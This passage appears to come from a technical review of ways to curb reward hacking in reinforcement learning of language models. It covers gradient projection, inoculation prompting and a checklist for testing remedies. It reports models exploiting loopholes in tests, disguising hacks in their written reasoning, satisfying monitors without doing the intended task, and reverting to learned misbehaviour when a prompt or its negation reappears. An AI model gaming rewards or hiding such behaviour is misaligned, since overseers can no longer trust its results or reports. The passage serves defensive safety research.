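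Another surprise is that hacking stopped under the training prompt, where the new penalty doesn't apply directly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hacking in general, so the policy samples it too rarely for rewards to establish it. If so, the method should work best on hacks that are rare at first. The method might also keep a policy from discovering a rare better solution, so it is a poor first choice when the missed solution would earn a higher reward.

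**Gradient projection.** Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction in which the weights can move. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and record how each weight matrix changes. A standard decomposition splits that change into directions ranked by size, and they keep the largest few as a trusted subspace. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient $G$ with its projection onto those directions:

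$$G' = U\Lambda U^\top G$$

The columns of $U$ are the trusted directions, and $\Lambda$ gives more weight to the larger ones. The rest of the gradient has no effect on the model.

A difference between runs led them to this. Between updates 20 and 80, the main direction of change stayed much the same in a clean run, with a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. In a run where the model learned to hack, the similarity was roughly 0.2 lower. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole and measured its true reward on problems without the loophole.

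| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Best of two methods that smooth the updates | 0.525 | 0.440 | 0.000 |
| Projection onto 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection onto 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection onto 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The observed reward approached its maximum within about 50 updates of ordinary training as the model learned the loophole, but had not done so after 400 updates with one trusted direction. Using more directions let the model learn more freely but weakened the protection.

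Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary. It tests one small model, and the method requires clean data for the same kind of task. The study also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen directions, which would show whether the clean data matters or whether any tight restriction on the updates would have a similar effect. The hack still earns more reward, so it could still appear in a longer run.

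### Permit the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that allows or requests the hack, then removes the instruction when training ends. The developer hopes the model will learn to hack when told to, rather than to hack in general. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes the run as a test for weaknesses in the environments, so that hacking counts as helpful behaviour.

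Forbidding the hack creates a conflict between the instruction and the reward, which permitting it removes. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested prompts ranging from requests to prohibitions. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking without preventing it, and the models often hid or disguised the hacks in their written reasoning.

Developers use inoculation for two purposes. The first is to keep a model that learns to hack from becoming dishonest or harmful in other ways. *Steering RL Training* reports that Anthropic achieved this during reinforcement learning on a large model. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes the effect as changing the model's motives but not its actions, though it acknowledges that existing experiments don't cleanly separate changes in motive from changes in action.

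The other purpose is to stop the hacking itself once the prompt is gone, and results conflict on whether this works. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models hacked in nearly 100% of attempts during training and almost never after the developers removed the instruction. On the LeetCode benchmark, *Steering RL Training* found only modest protection, with some runs hacking rarely and others almost always. The most protective prompt, which explained the loophole in detail, also harmed coding performance the most. The 23.3% hacking rate in Zhao and colleagues' experiment also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points.

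Nobody has shown what accounts for the difference. The prompt wording, model and task all varied, so success in one environment is weak evidence that a remedy will work in another.

The main drawback of inoculation is that the behaviour can come back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on data that led them to identify as Hitler. Models trained without inoculation did so in 31% of answers on one test. Inoculated models did so in nearly 100% when given the training prompt again. A second inoculation prompt produced quite different results, so this figure may not be typical. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

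Prompts other than the original can also trigger the behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that a close paraphrase can reactivate it, and tests further training that teaches the model to answer normally when the prompt appears again. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), even a negated version of the prompt often brought the behaviour back. A user who tells a coding agent not to exploit loopholes could therefore make it more likely to exploit them.

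Inoculating only some of the training examples may reduce the leakage. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared a selective method with plain inoculation under six kinds of prompt that didn't request the unwanted trait. The selective method leaked less in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33.

Inoculation doesn't help a policy that has missed a solution with higher reward. It makes the hack more common during training, which increases the hack's lead over other solutions and leaves fewer rollouts that could find them.

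### Check whether the remedy worked

1. **Run several seeds of each version.** Train with the remedy, without it, and in a copy of the environment that has no loophole. If three runs out of three stay clean, the true rate of failure could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Ten clean runs out of ten lower that limit to 26%. The runs should continue well past the point at which unprotected runs start to hack, because many remedies only delay it.

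2. **Measure the intended reward separately.** Use hidden tests or another measure that played no part in training. A monitor that supplied the penalty can't also judge the result, since the policy may have learned to satisfy it. Reading a sample of rollouts may reveal a replacement hack that neither measure detects.

3. **Change the conditions.** Test without the training prompt and, after inoculation, with paraphrases and negations of it. Small details of the loophole should change too. *Steering RL Training* gave the test function one of ten different names during evaluation, so that a model couldn't rely on having memorised the original.

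4. **Close the loophole and continue training.** As in the test for fixation, train a fresh copy of the starting model alongside the policy for comparison. Then reopen the loophole in a separate copy of the policy to see how quickly hacking returns.

5. **Compare honest performance with the unhackable run.** A remedy can prevent hacking by preventing the model from learning much at all, as the stronger KL penalty nearly did. The untrained model is too low a standard for this comparison. On the LeetCode benchmark, penalties and screening based on perfect knowledge of the hacks produced better programmers than training without the loophole, so even the unhackable run isn't an upper limit.
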